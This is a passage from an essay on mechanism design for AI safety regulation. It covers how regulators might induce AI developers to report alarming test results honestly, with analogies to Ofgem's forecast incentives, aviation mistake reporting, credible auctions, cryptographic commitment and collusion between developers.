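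People given a third description learned only that the others' reports determine a menu of prizes, and that they would get the prize on it that they had ranked highest. This raised the average score to 71% but had less effect on behaviour. These people ranked the prizes honestly 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had learned almost nothing. People who scored above roughly 75% to 80% were mostly honest, whichever description they had seen. A regulator that wanted to use the 60% rule should therefore probably show developers its menus and spend less time on the lottery's mathematics.

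### Would companies do better?

Large AI developers can hire economists, and they have far more money at stake than a student in a laboratory. Advice seems to help. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, students who got advice from the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank the hospitals correctly, although more careful students may also have been more likely to look for advice. But some students ranked the hospitals incorrectly even though they were highly educated and had used the same algorithm days earlier to choose their first job, so expertise in one's own field doesn't guarantee an understanding of incentives.

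An adviser could check the two-developer rule's eight truthfulness constraints by hand, and a table with thousands of constraints by computer. But the adviser would use the company's real preferences instead of the regulator's assumptions. If the company valued a pause at 5 instead of 6, the adviser would correctly tell it to hide an alarming result when its rival is alarmed too. Expert advice would therefore reduce mistakes under an exactly truthful rule but make dishonesty more likely under an approximately truthful one, such as a rule produced by a neural network.

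Developers would also have reason to check the regulator's assurances. The organizers of the American medical match once told students that honesty was their best strategy when it wasn't, and Google made a similar false claim in marketing its advertising auctions. Li believes both were genuine mistakes.

People can trust a rule even when the computation behind it is complicated. In an auction completed in 2017, the American telecoms regulator paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. Its computers had to find channels for the remaining stations without causing interference, a problem with up to 2.7 million constraints that most bidders couldn't have checked. But each station only had to decide whether to accept the current price, which fell from round to round, or quit and stay on air. Honesty was obviously the best strategy, whatever the computers were doing. A safety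 regulator could also use a computer to choose the price of a pause and show each developer only a simple offer.

### How Ofgem paid companies for honest forecasts

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's energy networks, has tried to make companies reveal private information by offering them a menu, called the Information Quality Incentive. Network companies know more than Ofgem about what their work will cost, and a high forecast can earn them a bigger allowance. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, the scheme set a benchmark by combining each company's forecast with Ofgem's own estimate, giving more weight to Ofgem's. The gap between the company's forecast and the benchmark determined the *sharing factor*, the share of any underspending that the company could keep.

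An invented menu shows how this can reward honesty. Suppose Ofgem estimates a company's costs at £100 million:

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share of any saving or overspending | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £100 million | 50% | None |
| £120 million | £105 million | 40% | £3 million |

A company with real costs of £100 million breaks even if it forecasts honestly. If it forecasts £120 million, it keeps 40% of a £5 million saving but pays the £3 million charge, so it loses £1 million. A company with real costs of £120 million loses £9 million if it forecasts honestly and £10 million if it forecasts £100 million.

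The menu stops working if companies can influence Ofgem's estimate, which has to rely partly on data they supply. If an inflated forecast raised the estimate to £110 million and moved the whole menu up with it, the company with costs of £100 million would gain £5 million.

Utility Week reported that Ofgem considered the incentive a failure and planned to drop it from its next round of price controls, RIIO-2. Ofgem also planned to end the fast track that had rewarded companies whose plans it approved at the first assessment. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, Ofgem proposed two measures for the electricity distribution networks: basing sharing rates on its confidence in the costs, and rewarding good plans through a Business Plan Incentive.

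The replacement relied more on Ofgem's judgement, which made it harder to predict. Maxine Frerk, a former partner at Ofgem, said in Utility Week's *RIIO2 business plan incentive 'remains a mystery'* that she still didn't know why some companies had received rewards and others penalties. A company can't respond well to an incentive if it can't tell what earns the reward. Ofgem has nevertheless kept the approach. Its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), which sets out methods for the following round, covers the Business Plan Incentive in a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives", and Oxera (2025) describes the incentive as rewarding "high-quality, credible, and efficient" plans.

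### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation gets people to report mistakes by protecting them from punishment. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia after misunderstanding an instruction from air traffic control. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA plane hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

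The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes.

Filing a report can also protect a pilot if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA then waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within 10 days, the violation was unintentional, and it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations found by the FAA in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

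Like the aviation scheme, an AI incident scheme could have one body collect reports and another punish. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. The aviation scheme also covers events that have already happened, whereas a developer that reports an alarming test result may have to delay its next product, and immunity from fines doesn't make up for that.

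### When the regulator remembers

Soviet factory managers held back output because planners raised the next year's target for any factory that beat the current one. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The companies Ofgem regulates had a similar reason for caution, because a company that reveals low costs in one price control may get a smaller allowance in the next.

In the two-developer example, suppose the regulator responds to an alarming report by requiring extra tests of the developer's next model, which lowers the developer's payoff by $L$. Under the 60% rule, without the extra tests, an alarmed developer gets 3.6 on average by telling the truth and 3 by hiding its result, so it lies if $L$ is more than 0.6. If it knows that its rival is alarmed, any $L$ above zero makes it lie.

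Under the mediator's rule, which pauses only if both developers report alarm, reporting honestly gives an alarmed developer an average payoff of 3, while hiding the result gives it 0. The developer can therefore accept a loss $L$ of up to 3 for reporting honestly. If the mediator also deletes the reports whenever it doesn't call a pause, the developer faces that loss only when it gets the pause it wanted, and honesty is the better strategy as long as $L$ is below 6.

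The ratchet effect may be weaker in AI than in electricity networks, because a test result describes a model that the developer may soon replace. Other private information lasts longer. For example, a developer that accepts a small payment to pause reveals that delays cost it little, so the regulator may offer it less next time.

The linear program extends to repeated reports. For one participant and a fixed number of rounds, a computer can find the best rule efficiently, with or without payments. With many rounds, even getting within a certain factor of the best result is computationally hard, and rules that ignore earlier reports do badly. These results assume that the designer can commit to all its decisions in advance. A regulator that can commit this way benefits from remembering past reports, but one that can't may do better if it never learns them.

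### Can developers check that the regulator follows the rule?

A regulator might also break the current rule without anyone noticing. If both developers report alarm under the 60% rule, they should get a pause and pay nothing. A dishonest regulator could tell each developer that its rival reported confidence and that the lottery picked a pause, then collect 4 from both. Each developer would see a result that the rule allows, and neither would discover the fraud unless they compared what they were told. A regulator that preferred pauses could also rig the lottery. A fair lottery would pick five pauses in a row about 8% of the time, so developers would need many rounds to be sure. If they expected a pause every time reports differed, alarmed developers would go back to hiding some of their results.

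In 2020, the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called a mechanism *credible* if its operator has no incentive to cheat in ways that no participant can detect. A sealed second-price auction isn't credible because the seller can invent a bid just below the winner's. They showed that, under standard assumptions, no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can combine credibility, truthfulness in dominant strategies and a single round of sealed bids. An ascending auction is credible and truthful but takes many rounds, while a sealed auction in which the winner pays her own bid is credible but not truthful.

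The rule holds up well even if the mediator cheats. A confident developer would notice if the mediator called a pause, because the rule allows one only if that developer has reported alarm. The mediator could secretly fail to call a pause when both developers are alarmed, but reporting alarm would still never leave either of them worse off than hiding it. In his 2017 paper, Li proves a general link between simplicity and trust. If the operator can promise each participant only what that participant can check, the rules it can carry out are exactly those that can make honesty obviously best.

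For other rules, cryptography can replace some of the trust. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to learn how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. If the publisher offered at least that much, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so he had no reason to understate what the work was worth to him. But the lawyer told the price to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that.

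In Canetti and colleagues' method, which doesn't need a lawyer, the designer first publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it. The designer also publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here it shows that the hidden rule rewards honesty and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. After the participants report, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rule. The method also works for lotteries, so a regulator could prove that it hadn't rigged the draw. The guarantee depends on problems such as factoring large numbers remaining hard, and AI developers might be among the first to find fast ways to solve them.

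The regulator still sees the reports, so the method doesn't prevent the ratchet effect. Another technique, *secure multiparty computation*, lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the private inputs. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without revealing their bids. Two developers could use it to find out only whether both were alarmed, though if the answer was no, an alarmed developer could work out that its rival was confident. But cryptography can't verify that a developer entered its real test result.

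### Two liars instead of one

A rule that deters one person from lying may not deter two who collude. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value a painting at $100 and $80. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays $80. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first gets the painting for free and can share the $80 saved with her.

The 60% rule gives two alarmed developers no reason to collude. Its payments only move money between them, so their combined gain is the total value of a pause, 12, multiplied by its probability:

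- If both tell the truth, the pause is certain and they gain 12.
- If one poses as confident, the chance of a pause is 60% and they gain 7.2 on average.
- If both do, there is no pause and they gain nothing.

No private payment between them can raise 7.2 above 12. Two confident developers have no reason to collude either, since colluding could only cause a pause that neither wants.

An alarmed developer and a confident one do have a reason to agree on a false report. Honest reports produce a 60% chance of a pause and a combined gain of 1.2, but if both report alarm, the pause is certain and their combined gain is 2. The alarmed developer could privately pay its rival 4.4 to report alarm falsely, leaving each 0.4 better off than if both were honest. Like a private deal to pause after an unlucky lottery, this benefits both at first but tempts alarmed developers to pose as confident.

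Rules that bring in outside money are much more vulnerable to false reports. The public fund described earlier pays each developer 4 when both report alarm. When reports differ, it takes 6 from the alarmed developer and gives the confident one 4. A confident developer with an alarmed rival ends up with 0 whether it tells the truth or fakes alarm, but faking alarm raises its rival's gain from 0 to 10. If both developers always report alarm, neither can gain by changing its report. They then always pause, and the fund loses 8 each time instead of 1 on average.

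*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tested people in a similar situation. Pairs of participants played workers who were either experts or beginners and reported which they were. Honesty was a dominant strategy, but a beginner could claim to be an expert without losing anything, which helped her partner and hurt the employer. When the choices had neutral names such as "Option A", the pairs followed this dishonest pattern in 60.8% of cases. In another version, where an additional option made lying slightly risky for beginners, the rate was only 11 percentage points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

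Making people type "I am an expert" reduced it by 38 to 39 points. A safety regulator could require a named executive to sign a plain statement about a specific test result, instead of choosing an option on a form. The behavior of students playing for a few dollars is weak evidence about executives, but the measure would cost very little.

The bets on correlated results could lead developers to hide an alarming result. Under each bet, a developer that reports confidence gains 1.25 if its rival does the same and loses 3.75 otherwise. If one developer has an alarming result and both report honestly, that developer gains 2 and the confident one loses 3.75. If they agree to report confidence, each gains 1.25. The confident developer is then 5 better off and can compensate its rival for the 0.75 it gave up. The regulator pays them a total of 2.5 and doesn't learn of the danger.

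Claudio Mezzetti's two-stage payments have an even simpler weakness. The regulator pays each developer an amount equal to the payoff its rival reports, so if both overstate their payoffs by 10, each receives 10 more.

With three developers, two can also collude against the third. If the developers want joint delays of 0, 3 and 12 months and the median rule applies, the first could pay the second to ask for no delay, which would reduce the median from 3 months to 0. The third developer would lose those three months for safety work, even though it had reported truthfully.
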